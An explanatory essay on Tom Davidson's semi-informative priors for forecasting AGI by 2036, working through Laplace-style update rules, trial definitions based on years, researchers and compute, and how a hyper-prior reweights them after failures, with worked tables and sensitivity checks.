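# Weighting trial definitions with a hyper-prior in Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors over AI timelines

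## Building a forecast from years, researchers or compute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work. Most forecasts of its arrival start from the technology: what present systems can do, how fast they improve, and how much computation a human-level system would need. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2021) instead examined how much can be inferred from the amount of effort people have put into building AGI and the fact that nobody has yet succeeded.

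Davidson imagines someone who goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, from which the field of AI is conventionally dated. Once a year, this person receives a message giving the inputs to AI research, such as the number of researchers and the amount of computation, and saying whether AGI exists yet. They know the general history of science and technology, but nothing about chess programs, neural networks, language models or what AI researchers themselves expect. Davidson asks what probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI arriving by some later year.

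Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. This could be one system or a collection of narrower ones. His headline figure, pr(AGI by 2036), is the probability of AGI by the end of 2036, given none by the end of 2020. He chose 2036 to allow comparison with a 2016 estimate by Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, who put the chance of "transformative" AI within twenty years above 10%. Davidson reaches his overall estimate of about 8% by weighting several forecasting rules, each simple enough to calculate by hand, and then revising the weights.

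### From Laplace's rule to a single update rule

The calculation is based on Pierre-Simon Laplace's sunrise problem, which is to find the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, assumed that every value of that chance was equally likely at the outset, and arrived at (N + 1)/(N + 2). For AGI, where every trial so far has failed, the same rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures. With one trial per calendar year, there were 64 failures from 1957 to 2020, so the chance is 1/66 for 2021 and 20% for the sixteen years from 2021 through 2036.

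Laplace's rule, applied from the start of AI research in 1956, gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years. Nobody at Dartmouth had grounds for such high probabilities. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with one-month trials. The rule assumes complete ignorance of the task, but even someone in 1956 who knew nothing about AI would have known that very ambitious research projects seldom succeed in their first year. The early optimism still inflates later estimates, so the 20% for 2036 is too high as well.

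Davidson's remedy is to let the forecaster choose the starting point. Each trial still has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, but a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves over the values from 0 to 1) now expresses the uncertainty about it. Two numbers fix the curve. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is its average: the chance of success before anyone has tried. The number of virtual successes, v, sets how tightly the curve clusters around that average. After n failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is

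1/(N + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2, v = 1. The v successes are called "virtual" because the forecaster is treated as having already seen them in v × N imaginary trials before the real ones begin. The more imaginary trials there are, the less the real failures lower the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, then after 100 failures the estimate is 1/200 with v = 1, 1/110 with v = 10, and 1/1,100 with v = 0.1. Davidson finds the last two updates unreasonable, prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1, and mostly uses 1.

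That choice also makes the algebra very short. Write b for N − 1. The chance that trial number j fails, given that all the earlier ones failed, is (b + j − 1)/(b + j). Multiply these fractions together and each numerator cancels the denominator before it, so the chance of n failures in a row is

likelihood = b/(b + n).

This is the probability that the rule gave, in advance, to there being no AGI by now. The same cancellation over the next m trials gives the chance of at least one success among them:

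forecast = m/(b + n + m).

The likelihood is exactly one half when n = b, so b is the number of trials by which the forecaster originally thought AGI as likely as not. The formulas also solve the slicing problem, because their results depend only on the ratios between b, n and m. Switching from years to months multiplies all three by twelve and doesn't change the answers, provided the forecaster lowers the first-trial probability to match.

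For calendar years, Davidson's central first-trial probability is 1/300, so b = 299. The likelihood of 64 failures is then 299/363, or 0.82, and the forecast for the remaining sixteen years is 16/379, or 4.2%. The failures change the forecast surprisingly little. They lower the annual probability from 1/300 to 1/364, and keeping it at 1/300 would give a forecast of only 5.2%.

*Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter summary of the work, explains how Davidson chose 1/300. He reasons that scientific fields often reach ambitious goals within decades, so AGI deserved at least a 5% chance in its first fifty years, or roughly 1/1000 a year. Because technologies that transform work and society are rare, he caps the annual chance at about 1/100. He settles on 1/300 within that range by judgment, after also looking at other technologies now under development and at how long mathematical conjectures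 stay open.

Davidson calls all of these arguments fairly weak, and the choice of first-trial probability affects the forecast more than any other. Raising it from 1/1000 to 1/100 raises the forecast for 2036 from 1.5% to 8.9%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an otherwise helpful illustrated guide, mistakenly gives the first-trial probability as 4%, which is the forecast for 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would imply a 50% chance of AGI by 1980.

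The regime start-time, the date from which one counts failures, matters much less at these low probabilities. Counting from 2000, when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a brain's, raises the forecast from 4.2% to 4.8%. One could also count from 5000 BC, arguing that people have been trying to automate their work since then. Because an ancient year saw far less technical progress than a modern one, Davidson scales the early years down by population, economic growth or technological progress. The millennia before 1956 then amount to between 139 and 220 modern years, and the forecast is near 3%. Counting every year equally would give thousands of failures and a forecast of 0.22%.

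A more basic objection is that the model treats research as a series of trials, each with the same fixed chance of success. This makes 1957 the likeliest single year for AGI, which is absurd if AGI needs many steps. Davidson accepts this and tries models in which several independent problems must all be solved. Holding the chance of success in the first hundred years fixed, he finds that requiring a hundred such problems would raise the 2036 forecast from 4.2% to 6.9%, because probability moves from the early years to later ones. This result assumes a forecaster who does not know how many of the problems remain. Someone who believed that several independent problems were still unsolved would get a much lower number.

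### Counting researchers

If a trial is a calendar year, each year counts the same whether ten people or ten thousand work on AI. To account for the amount of research, Davidson redefines a trial as a 1% increase in the field's total researcher-years to date.

Davidson defines a trial as a percentage increase in total researcher-years rather than as a single researcher-year. If every researcher-year had the same chance of success, nearly all the probability of AGI would fall within one or two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of total effort. Because the number of researchers has been growing exponentially, that range would span only about twenty years. This is too precise for a forecaster who doesn't know whether AGI takes a hundred thousand researcher-years or a hundred million. Percentage steps spread the probability over many orders of magnitude.

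There is an economic argument for the same choice. It uses a standard model of research from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ L A^φ.

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ measures how much past progress helps or hinders further progress. Through the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while the growth rate of technology stayed roughly constant, which implies that φ is below 1. The solution to the equation is then A = kR^m, where R is the total number of researcher-years to date, k is a constant and m = 1/(1 − φ). Each 1% increase in R therefore raises A by a fixed percentage, which is 2.01% if φ is 0.5. If we also assume that every 1% improvement in technology has the same unknown chance of yielding AGI, then the chance is also constant for each 1% increase in R.

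The forecast depends heavily on that last premise, which no data support. Davidson defends it by arguing that impressive breakthroughs do not seem to become more frequent with each further percent of progress. The obvious alternative, assigning equal chances to equal absolute amounts of progress, brings back the narrow peak that he was trying to avoid.

He still needs a first-trial probability for the new kind of trial. He has no good figures on how many researcher-years ambitious technologies usually take, so he derives the new probability from the calendar-year one, 1/300. He chose 1/300 with a typical research field in mind, and he expects such a field to grow by 4.3% a year, the average growth rate of the effective number of American researchers between 1930 and 2014. He sets the new probability so that a field growing at this rate gets the same forecasts as it does with calendar-year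 trials. Each year, such a field goes through about 4.2 steps of 1%, so 1/300 per year becomes roughly 1/1,270 per step.

It is easier to keep 1/300 and convert the growth instead. The number of 1% steps between two totals is proportional to the logarithm of their ratio, which gives

equivalent years = calendar years × ln(1 + actual growth) / ln(1 + expected growth).

An equivalent year is the amount of growth that counts as much as one calendar-year trial. In the summary, Davidson gives a field roughly one trial a year if it grows at 4%, two at 8% and three at 12%.

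Davidson uses 11% for the actual annual growth of AI research. His preferred source is the 2019 edition of the AI Index, an annual statistical report, in which peer-reviewed AI papers grew by 11.4% a year over two decades. At 11% growth, each calendar year counts for about 2.5 equivalent years, so the 64 years to 2020 become about 159. The likelihood drops to 299/458, or 0.65. Sixteen more years add about 40 trials, and the forecast is 8.0%, nearly double the calendar-year figure. Fast growth adds more trials to the years ahead, but it also means that more trials have already failed.

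The number of papers is only a proxy for the number of researchers, and Davidson's other sources give growth rates from 3% to 21%. Those extremes give forecasts of 3.2% and 11%. The expected growth rate is just as disputable, since young fields may well grow faster than research as a whole. If the right benchmark is 8.6%, the highest rate for an individual field in his data, then AI's growth is only slightly unusual and the forecast falls to 5.1%. The calculation also applies one growth rate to the whole period since 1956, although the AI Index figure covers only the last twenty years of that period.

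### Counting compute

Many people in AI think progress comes mainly from compute, the amount of computation used to develop a system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). To model this view, Davidson defines a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute that anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Total compute across all AI research would fit the theory better but is harder to measure. The earlier reasons for using percentages also apply here.

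To get a first-trial probability he needs an exchange rate between compute and researchers. He calls it X: the number of doublings of compute that have the same chance of producing AGI as one doubling of total researcher-years. His evidence is an analysis by the AI company OpenAI of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Over seven years better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 44, which is about 5.5 halvings. At 11% annual growth, total researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period. One doubling of research had therefore done the work of about 5.5 doublings of compute, and Davidson takes 5 as his central value. The conversion becomes

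equivalent years = ln(final compute / initial compute) / (X × ln(1 + expected growth)).

With X = 5, compute must grow by about 23% to count for one year.

The starting point is the compute one dollar bought in 1956. From then until 2020, the price of computation fell by eleven orders of magnitude, and spending on the largest system rose from one dollar to $4.6 million, the estimated cost of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Together these changes multiply compute by about 4.6 × 10¹⁷, or roughly 193 equivalent years, and the likelihood is 0.61. The one-dollar start is arbitrary, but starting from a hundred dollars would make little difference because the total rise is more than seventeen orders of magnitude. A footnote in Davidson's report instead has the price falling by 13.5 orders of magnitude. The published forecasts fit the figure of eleven, and the larger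 figure would lower them only slightly.

The forecast for 2036 depends on how much is spent on training. Davidson assumes that the price of compute falls another hundredfold. The forecast is then 6.9% if the largest system costs $100 million to train and 12% if it costs $100 billion. (His table for the $100 billion case is mislabeled "$100 million".) The exchange rate, X, matters about as much. With $100 billion of spending, the forecast is 22% if X = 1 and 8.1% if X = 10.

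X is therefore a weak point in the argument. It is based on one benchmark in one branch of AI, and it leaves out what researchers contribute besides efficiency, such as entirely new designs. It also relies on evidence that the thought experiment excludes, since the hermit doesn't know about ImageNet. Davidson acknowledges this and says he uses the result only as a light anchor.

### Two rules based on biology

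Another way to set the compute rule's first-trial probability uses neither X nor the calendar-year figure. One picks an amount of compute by which AGI seems as likely as not and sets b to the number of trials needed to reach it. Davidson takes his amounts from biology.

The lifetime anchor is based on the learning a person does while growing up. Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague of Davidson's, had estimated that about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would match the brain's performance on cognitive tasks. Thirty years contain about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by mature adulthood. The rule assigns a 50% chance to AGI being developed by the time a single system has used that much compute. As before, the count starts from the compute one dollar could buy in 1956.

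The evolutionary anchor is based on the evolution of the brain instead of one lifetime. Another colleague, Ajeya Cotra, had estimated that all animal nervous systems performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP over the course of evolution, and the rule gives AGI a 50% chance by the time computation reaches that level. The count of failures also starts much later, at 10²¹ FLOP. This threshold assumes that the first AGI will need at least as much computing power as a brain and that its developers must run it for about two weeks to fix bugs. No attempt below the threshold could then have succeeded, so earlier failures carry no information.

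Davidson decides against starting the lifetime anchor at 10²¹ as well, because this would put half of the probability into three orders of magnitude and raise the 2036 forecast to between 30% and 50%, far more confidence than such loose analogies justify. He does not literally believe any of the biological hypotheses, and includes them partly because their results are close to his others. Some readers will think 50% is too low for the evolutionary figure, because they expect that rerunning all of evolution would be enough. Beta distributions represent that belief badly, because their long tails force a forecaster who wants near-certainty by a distant point to put a lot of probability close to the start. For anyone with such an end-point in mind, he recommends spreading the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude in between, which gives 15% by 2036 with $100 million of spending and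 29% with $100 billion.

The table shows the results of the two formulas for all five rules. The results for the three compute rules are based on the largest system in 2036 costing $1 billion to train, the figure Davidson uses in his central estimate.

| Rule | Unit of counting | Even odds at (b) | Failed by 2020 (n) | Added by 2036 (m) | Likelihood | pr(AGI by 2036) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
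| Calendar year | years | 299 | 64 | 16 | 0.82 | 4.2% |
| Researcher-year | equivalent years | 299 | 159 | 40 | 0.65 | 8.0% |
| Compute, X = 5 | equivalent years | 299 | 193 | 47 | 0.61 | 8.8% |
| Lifetime anchor | tenfold increases in compute | 18.2 | 17.7 | 4.3 | 0.51 | 11% |
| Evolutionary anchor | tenfold increases in compute | 20 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 0.89 | 16% |

In the last two rows, the evolutionary anchor gives a higher forecast than the lifetime anchor, even though it puts even odds at 10¹⁷ times more compute. This is because the two anchors start counting at different points. Measured from those points, they put even odds at nearly the same distance, 18 and 20 tenfold increases in compute. By 2020, compute had covered almost all of that distance without success under the lifetime anchor, which roughly halves the probability of success per further tenfold increase, while the count under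 the evolutionary anchor had only just begun.

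## Updating the weights on the trial definitions

The five rules give values of pr(AGI by 2036) between 4.2% and 16%, and the calculations don't show which way of counting effort is right, so Davidson takes a weighted average. Each rule is a prior, a set of probabilities that someone could have held before seeing the evidence. The starting weights on the rules are therefore a prior over priors, or hyper-prior.

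The procedure has five steps:

1. Give each rule a starting weight, according to how plausible it was before anyone had tried to build AGI.
2. Calculate each rule's likelihood of no AGI by 2020.
3. Multiply each weight by the matching likelihood.
4. Divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the new weights add up to 1.
5. Average the rules' forecasts for 2036, using the new weights.

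Steps 2 to 4 apply Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, and the likelihoods affect the new weights only through their ratio. In the simplest case, which Davidson gives in a footnote, two rules start with equal weights and have likelihoods of 50% and 25%. The ratio is 2 to 1, so the weights become 67% and 33%.

### Choosing the starting weights

For step 1, Davidson suggests that a rule deserves less weight the more speculative its reasoning. This counts mostly against the compute rules, which need either an exchange rate from a single image benchmark or an analogy with biology. But a rule may deserve more weight if it uses more information and, unlike the calendar-year rule, the researcher-year and compute rules account for how fast the field's inputs have grown.

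The remaining consideration is the risk of counting that growth twice. Someone who settled on 1/300 a year may already have been expecting AI to attract people and hardware at an unusual pace, or thinking of other fields that grew unusually fast. In that case their estimate already includes the growth, and they should lean towards the calendar-year rule. Davidson says he tried to avoid this when choosing 1/300, so he sets the point aside. He finds the other two considerations about equally persuasive, and since they point in opposite directions, he gives each of the three trial definitions a third of the weight. No formula converts a judgement such as "speculative" into a percentage, so another forecaster could reasonably choose quite different weights.

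Davidson insists that the starting weights must not reflect the fact that AGI has not arrived. For example, giving a rule a low starting weight because it implied that AGI would probably come early would be a mistake. The likelihood already penalises the rule for that, so a low starting weight would penalise it again.

A bad rule does not need an extra penalty, because updating already reduces its weight. Suppose half the weight goes to Laplace's original rule and half to the calendar-year rule. Under Laplace's rule, 64 failures in a row had a probability of only 1/65, so its weight drops from 50% to under 2%. A forecaster may still give the rule less weight in advance because it was implausible even in 1956. In practice, it is hard to separate that judgment from the rule's later failure, since anyone choosing weights in 2021 knows how the previous 64 years turned out. A rule that made AGI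 likely by 1980 will seem implausible partly because of hindsight.

### A worked example

Put 50% on the calendar-year rule and 50% on the researcher-year rule, with AI research growing at 11% a year.

| | Calendar year | Researcher-year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 50% | 50% |
| Likelihood of no AGI by 2020 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Weight × likelihood | 0.412 | 0.327 |
| Updated weight | 56% | 44% |
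| pr(AGI by 2036) | 4.2% | 8.0% |

The two products add up to 0.739, which is the pair's combined probability of no AGI by 2020. Dividing each product by this sum gives the updated weights. The average forecast is 6.1% with static weights and 5.9% with updated weights. Both figures, and the 44%, match Davidson's table. A forecaster who had already cut the researcher-year rule's weight to 44% because AGI had not appeared, and who then ran the update, would end up with a weight of 39%.

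The forecast barely changes because, under both rules, 2020 was more likely than not to pass without AGI. The update moves about six percentage points of weight between two forecasts less than four points apart, so the average falls by only 0.2 points. Epoch AI lists the hyper-prior among the extensions that mostly have little effect on Davidson's final numbers, and its effect is small for this pair of rules.

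The 64 failures also lower the estimate mainly through the update within each rule, before the weights change. Without the failures, the two rules would give 5.1% and 11.7% for a sixteen-year period with the same growth, an average of 8.4%. Updating within each rule lowers the average to 6.1%, and updating the weights lowers it to 5.9%. Using the failures in both steps does not count them twice, because the first step updates how hard AGI is if a given rule is correct and the second updates which rule is correct.

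Davidson checked whether each rule should update less on failures, given that the weights also shift between rules. With 0.5 virtual successes, a rule that starts at 1/300 a year falls to 1/500 after a hundred failures. An even split between rules that start at 1/200 and 1/600 has the same initial average but falls to 1/550. Raising the number of virtual successes to 0.65 brings the split's average back to 1/500, and he considers this adjustment very small.

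### Why the weights cannot stay fixed

Updating the weights makes little difference in the worked example. Davidson at first thought that updating them was optional and that static weights might even be better. He changed his mind because of two arguments, both about a red button.

In the first, a coin toss has set the button so that each press has either an 80% or a 1% chance of making a popping sound. Before anyone presses it, the chance of a pop is the average, 40.5%. If the first press is silent, the probability of the 80% setting should fall from 50% to 17%, and the chance of a pop on the next press to 14%. Static weights would leave that chance at 40.5%.

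In the second argument, a forecaster called Alex puts half his weight on the rule that each press has a 50% chance of making a sound, and half on the rule that the button never makes a sound. He keeps these weights whatever happens, so before every press he puts the chance of a sound at 25%. The probability of three silent presses is then 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%, which leaves a 58% chance of at least one sound. Over ten presses, the same method gives 94%. But half of Alex's weight is on a button that never makes a sound, so his answer should never exceed 50%. If he instead works out what each rule implies for all three presses together and averages the results, he gets 44%.

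Updating the weights removes the conflict. One silent press lowers the weight on the button working from 1/2 to 1/3, and a second lowers it to 1/5. The chances of a sound on the three presses are then 1/4, 1/6 and 1/10, so the chance of at least one sound is again 44%. Static weights can also underestimate a probability, as when they give a 1/16 chance that the first two presses both sound. The correct chance is 1/8, because a sound on the first press would prove that the button works.

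Anyone who knows how Alex calculates can take money from him with no risk. Davidson mentions this without setting out the bets, but the following would work. Before the first press, Alex sells for $28 a ticket that pays $64 if any of the three presses makes a sound. He considers the price fair because he puts the chance of a sound at 44%. He then bets on a sound at each press until he hears one. He accepts odds of three to one because he puts the chance at 25% each time. He risks $9 to win $27 on the first press, $12 to win $36 on the second, and $16 to win $48 on the third.

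If the button sounds on any of the three presses, Alex gains a net $27 on the presses but loses $36 on the ticket. If it never sounds, he loses $37 on the presses and keeps the $28 from the ticket. Either way he loses $9 overall. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and the usual conclusion is that a person's probabilities should never make one possible.

The rules in Alex's example have fixed chances, but static weights give ambiguous forecasts even when the rules lower their estimates after each failure, as Davidson's rules for AGI do. In a footnote, he replaces the 50% rule with Laplace's, under which the chance of a sound falls after every silent press, and the press-by-press total still reaches 51% by the fourth press. Likewise, with static weights, the chance of AGI by 2022 depends on whether one averages the rules' two-year forecasts or averages their forecasts for 2021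 and 2022 separately and then combines the results.

### Forecasting one year at a time

Each further year without AGI is another failure, which counts more heavily against some rules than others. Another of Davidson's footnotes therefore recommends updating the 2020 weights year by year when forecasting further ahead. The forecaster first uses the 2020 weights to calculate the chance of AGI in 2021, then supposes that 2021 has passed without AGI, updates the weights, calculates the chance for 2022, and repeats this to the end of the period.

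All of this reduces to a single formula. Let L(t) be a rule's likelihood of no AGI by the end of year t, and let S(t) be the sum of starting weight × L(t) over all the rules. At the end of year t − 1, a rule with starting weight w has an updated weight of w × L(t − 1)/S(t − 1). Its probability of no AGI in year t, given none before, is L(t)/L(t − 1). When we multiply the two, L(t − 1) cancels, and adding up the results for all the rules gives S(t)/S(t − 1). Now multiply these fractions together for the years 2021 to 2036. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, and only S(2036)/S(2020) remains. The forecast is therefore

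pr(AGI by 2036) = 1 − (sum of weight × likelihood to 2036) / (sum of weight × likelihood to 2020),

where the weights are the starting weights. In the worked example, the likelihoods to 2036 are 0.789 for calendar years and 0.601 for researcher-years. The two sums are 0.6951 and 0.7385, and the formula gives 5.9%, as before.

Step 5 of the procedure gives the same answer because it averages forecasts for the whole sixteen years, which already include the effect of failures along the way. Revising the weights each year is necessary only when one averages the rules' forecasts for single years. Here, averaging single-year forecasts with the 2020 weights throughout gives 5.90% instead of 5.88%, but the error grows with longer horizons and with rules that disagree more.

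### What a change in weight means

The researcher-year rule lost weight in the example because AI research grew quickly. Both rules start from 1/300 and differ only in how many failures they count by 2020 (64 for calendar years and 159 for researcher-years). If AI research had grown at 4.3% a year, the rate Davidson expects of a typical field, the likelihoods would have been identical and the weights would have stayed at 50%. At 3%, the slowest growth in his sources, the researcher-year rule's weight would have risen to 51%.

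Davidson observes that when trials come twice as fast as expected, the chance of AGI within N years equals the chance that the calendar-year rule gives for 2N years. Conversely, at a steady 11% growth, the researcher-year rule is arithmetically equivalent to a calendar-year rule with a first-trial probability of about 1/122. Both have a likelihood of 0.65 and forecast 8.0%. Splitting the weight between calendar years and researcher-years therefore amounts to splitting it between two views of how hard AGI would be, 1/300 a year and 1/122 a year, and the update shifts weight towards the harder one, 1/300. The researcher-year rule and its calendar-year equivalent give different forecasts only if growth changes, because the change would affect only the researcher-year forecast.

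So the loss of weight is not direct evidence that researchers matter less than the passage of time. Someone convinced that researchers drive progress could conclude from the absence of AGI that it takes more research than they had thought. If they had started from about 1/740 per equivalent year instead of 1/300, the researcher-year rule would have had the same likelihood as the calendar-year rule and lost no weight.

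The update also cannot show whether research or compute matters more, because the exchange rate X in the compute rule that starts from 1/300 is already an assumption about this. Doubling X from 5 to 10 halves the number of equivalent years and raises the rule's likelihood from 0.61 to 0.76. The compute rule therefore keeps more weight if one thinks compute matters less compared with research.

Finding out what drives progress would require looking at the progress itself, for instance at whether AI systems improve faster when compute grows faster than the number of researchers. Such findings could justify different starting weights or a different X. But Davidson's imagined forecaster, isolated since 1956, sees only the inputs and whether AGI exists yet.

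## How much the weights change the forecast

Davidson ran seven comparisons, including the worked example, in which updating the weights lowered the forecast by 0.2 percentage points. In each, he split the starting weight equally between the calendar-year rule and another rule, then compared the forecasts with static and updated weights. For the compute rules, he assumed that the largest system in 2036 costs $100 billion to train.

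| Rule paired with calendar years | Failures counted from | Static forecast | Updated forecast | Final weight of paired rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-year, 11% growth | 1956 | 6.1% | 5.9% | 44% |
| Researcher-year, 21% growth | 1956 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 38% |
| Researcher-year, 21% growth | 2000 | 9.9% | 9.7% | 48% |
| Compute, X = 5 | 1956 | 8.4% | 7.8% | 43% |
| Compute, X = 1 | 1956 | 13% | 8.3% | 23% |
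| Lifetime anchor | 1956 | 10% | 8.6% | 38% |
| Evolutionary anchor | 10²¹ FLOP | 13% | 14% | 55% |

With two rules, updating changes the forecast by the weight that shifts between them multiplied by the difference between their forecasts, so the change is large only when both the shift and the difference are large. For compute with X = 1, updating shifts 27 percentage points of weight between rules whose forecasts differ by more than 17 points, which lowers the overall forecast by almost 5 points.

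Setting X to 1 means a doubling of compute counts as much as a doubling of total researcher-years. Compute grew so much between 1956 and 2020 that the 64 calendar years become about 970 equivalent years. Under this rule, the chance of no AGI by 2020 was therefore only 24%, compared with 82% under the calendar-year rule, and the rule loses more than half its weight when the weights are updated on AGI not having arrived by then.

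Updating the weights makes the choice of X less important. With static weights, lowering X from 5 to 1 raises the pair's forecast from 8.4% to 13%. With updated weights, the forecast rises only from 7.8% to 8.3%, because setting X to 1 also made AGI more likely by 2020, so the compute rule loses more weight when AGI hasn't arrived by then. This requires another rule to take up the lost weight, so someone who relies only on compute with X = 1 still gets 22%.

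Updating raises the forecast only for the evolutionary anchor. Its late start leaves few failures to count, so its likelihood is higher than the calendar-year rule's, and updating moves weight towards its higher forecast. This is an exception to Davidson's summary of the seven results, in which he says that updating lowers forecasts, though not by much. He adds that the effect is negligible when the start is late.

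The rise is also smaller than the table suggests. Recalculated with the formulas, the evolutionary anchor's final weight is 52%, not 55%, and the forecast rises from 13.1% to 13.5%. A weight of 55% would require a likelihood of almost exactly 1, as if there had been no failures.

Davidson's rule of thumb is that updating the weights pulls forecasts above 10% down to between 5% and 10%, lowers those already in that range by up to about two percentage points, and barely affects those below 5%. A footnote mentions an exception, which puts equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/2 and 1/1000. By the formulas, updating lowers that forecast from 10.6% to 1.8%.

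### Mixing first-trial probabilities

The same method works for uncertainty about the first-trial probability. Davidson tested this with calendar-year trials counted from 1956. Starting with equal weights on 1/100 and 1/1000, the ends of his preferred range, the forecast is 5.2% if the weights stay fixed and 4.4% if they are updated. With 1/10 added as a third equally weighted possibility, updating lowers the forecast from 9.5% to 5.4%. A first-year chance of 1/10 implied an 88% chance of AGI by 2020. Because AGI had not arrived by then, the weight on 1/10 drops from a third to 7.4%, while the weight on 1/1000 grows to 56%.

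When both values are very low, updating barely changes the forecast. With equal initial weights on 1/1000 and 1/10,000, the forecast moves from 0.82% to 0.80% and the weights become 49% and 51%, because both values made it very likely that there would be no AGI by 2020. The failures so far are strong evidence against the view that AGI is easy, but they are weak evidence about whether it is hard or extremely hard.

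### The weight on AGI being impossible

Under all five rules, AGI arrives eventually if the inputs keep growing. Davidson adds a sixth entry to the mixture, "AGI impossible", to allow for the possibility that it never arrives. Its forecast is always zero and its likelihood is always 1, so it gains weight with every failure. How much it gains depends on the other rules in the mixture. The table shows the case where it starts at 20% and a single calendar-year rule has the other 80%.

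| First-trial probability | Weight on "AGI impossible" by 2020 | Forecast without it | Forecast with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 12% | 7.9% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 16% | 7.7% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 18% | 5.9% |

By the formulas, the forecast peaks at 8.2% when the first-trial probability is 1/33, and no calendar-year rule can push it higher. Above that probability, the forecast falls. A high first-trial probability makes the absence of AGI to date so unlikely that most of the weight ends up on the hypothesis that AGI is impossible.

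Laplace's rule is even more extreme. When a reader, Nuño Sempere, said he was tempted to keep using it, Davidson replied with an example in the comments of *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* (Open Philanthropy, 2021). If Laplace's rule starts at 80% and "AGI impossible" at 20%, the weight on impossibility rises to 92% by 2020, and pr(AGI by 2036) is 1.6%. Calculating from the formulas gives a slightly larger swing, with a weight of 94% and a forecast of 1.1%. Replacing Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2 with 1/100 raises the forecast to 6.3%.

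Davidson finds such large shifts towards impossibility implausible, and takes them as strong evidence against first-trial probabilities above 1/20 and weak evidence against those above 1/100. However, the shifts are this large partly because the table allows only two possibilities, so any weight the rule loses must go to impossibility. If the 80% is split equally between first-trial probabilities of 1/10 and 1/300, "AGI impossible" ends at 35% instead of 67%, because much of the lost weight goes to the more cautious 1/300 rule. The example shows that a forecaster shouldn't combine one very optimistic rule with impossibility and nothing in between.

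The weight on "AGI impossible" also rises from its initial 20% when it is paired with other trial definitions. It reaches 28% with the researcher-year definition at 11% growth, and 50% with the compute definition at X = 1, where including "AGI impossible" halves the forecast from 22% to 11%. It reaches only 22% with the evolutionary anchor, which has a late start. For the lifetime anchor, Davidson reports 38%, but the formulas give 33%, which also fits his forecasts for that case (16% without "AGI impossible" and 11% with it).

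### Reproducing the central estimate

For his central estimate, Davidson gives 30% of the starting weight to each of the three trial definitions and 10% to "AGI impossible". He splits the compute share unequally, with half of it on the evolutionary anchor. He says he set the weights by intuition. He also assumes that the first-trial probability is 1/300 wherever a rule needs one, that AI research grows at 11% a year, and that the largest system in 2036 costs $1 billion to train.

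He doesn't print the updated weights. The ones below, like the last column, are recalculated from his inputs.

| Rule | Starting weight | Likelihood | Updated weight | pr(AGI by 2036) | Points contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 30% | 0.82 | 33% | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| Researcher-year | 30% | 0.65 | 26% | 8.0% | 2.1 |
| Compute, X = 5 | 5% | 0.61 | 4% | 8.8% | 0.4 |
| Lifetime anchor | 10% | 0.51 | 7% | 11% | 0.7 |
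| Evolutionary anchor | 15% | 0.89 | 18% | 16% | 2.8 |
| AGI impossible | 10% | 1 | 13% | 0% | 0 |

The contributions add up to a forecast of 7.4%. Static weights would give 7.6%. The published report has 7.3% in a footnote, 7.5% in its table of results and "about 8%" in the summary. These differences are too small to matter, and Davidson says that precision beyond one significant figure isn't meaningful.

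The fall from 7.6% to 7.4% comes entirely from "AGI impossible", whose weight grows from 10% to 13%. If we remove it and scale up the weights of the other five rules, the forecast rises slightly, from 8.4% with static weights to 8.5% with updated ones. Among those five, the evolutionary anchor's gain slightly outweighs the losses of the researcher-year rule and the other two compute rules.

The evolutionary anchor starts with 15% of the weight but provides almost two fifths of the final forecast, and the three compute rules together provide more than half. Putting all the compute weight on the X = 5 rule would lower the central estimate to 5.8%, while putting it all on the evolutionary anchor would raise it to 8.5%. The choice among the three compute rules, which rests on intuition, can therefore change the estimate over ten times as much as updating the weights does.

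### Comparing the sensitivities

The next table changes one input of the central estimate at a time and updates the weights in every row except the second. All the figures are recalculated.

| Change to the central estimate | pr(AGI by 2036) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| Static weights | 7.6% |
| All 90% on calendar years | 3.7% |
| All 90% on researcher-years | 6.8% |
| All 90% on compute, divided as before | 12% |
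| First-trial probability of 1/1000 | 4.8% |
| First-trial probability of 1/100 | 10% |
| Largest system costs $100 million | 6.6% |
| Largest system costs $100 billion | 8.8% |
| No weight on "AGI impossible" | 8.5% |
| 20% on "AGI impossible" | 6.3% |
| Failures counted from 2000 for calendar years and researcher-years | 8.1% |
| 0.5 virtual successes | 6.5% |

The choice of starting weights can move the forecast by about eight percentage points, while updating those weights moves it by about 0.2. Someone who disagrees with the central estimate because they think compute drives progress therefore disagrees about the starting weights, and the failures up to 2020 do little to settle that disagreement.

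Changing the first-trial probability moves the forecast by more than five percentage points. The effect would be larger if it applied to every rule, but the odds for the two biological anchors don't depend on the first-trial probability. When that probability is 1/1000, the forecast is 4.8%, and the two anchors account for about two thirds of it.

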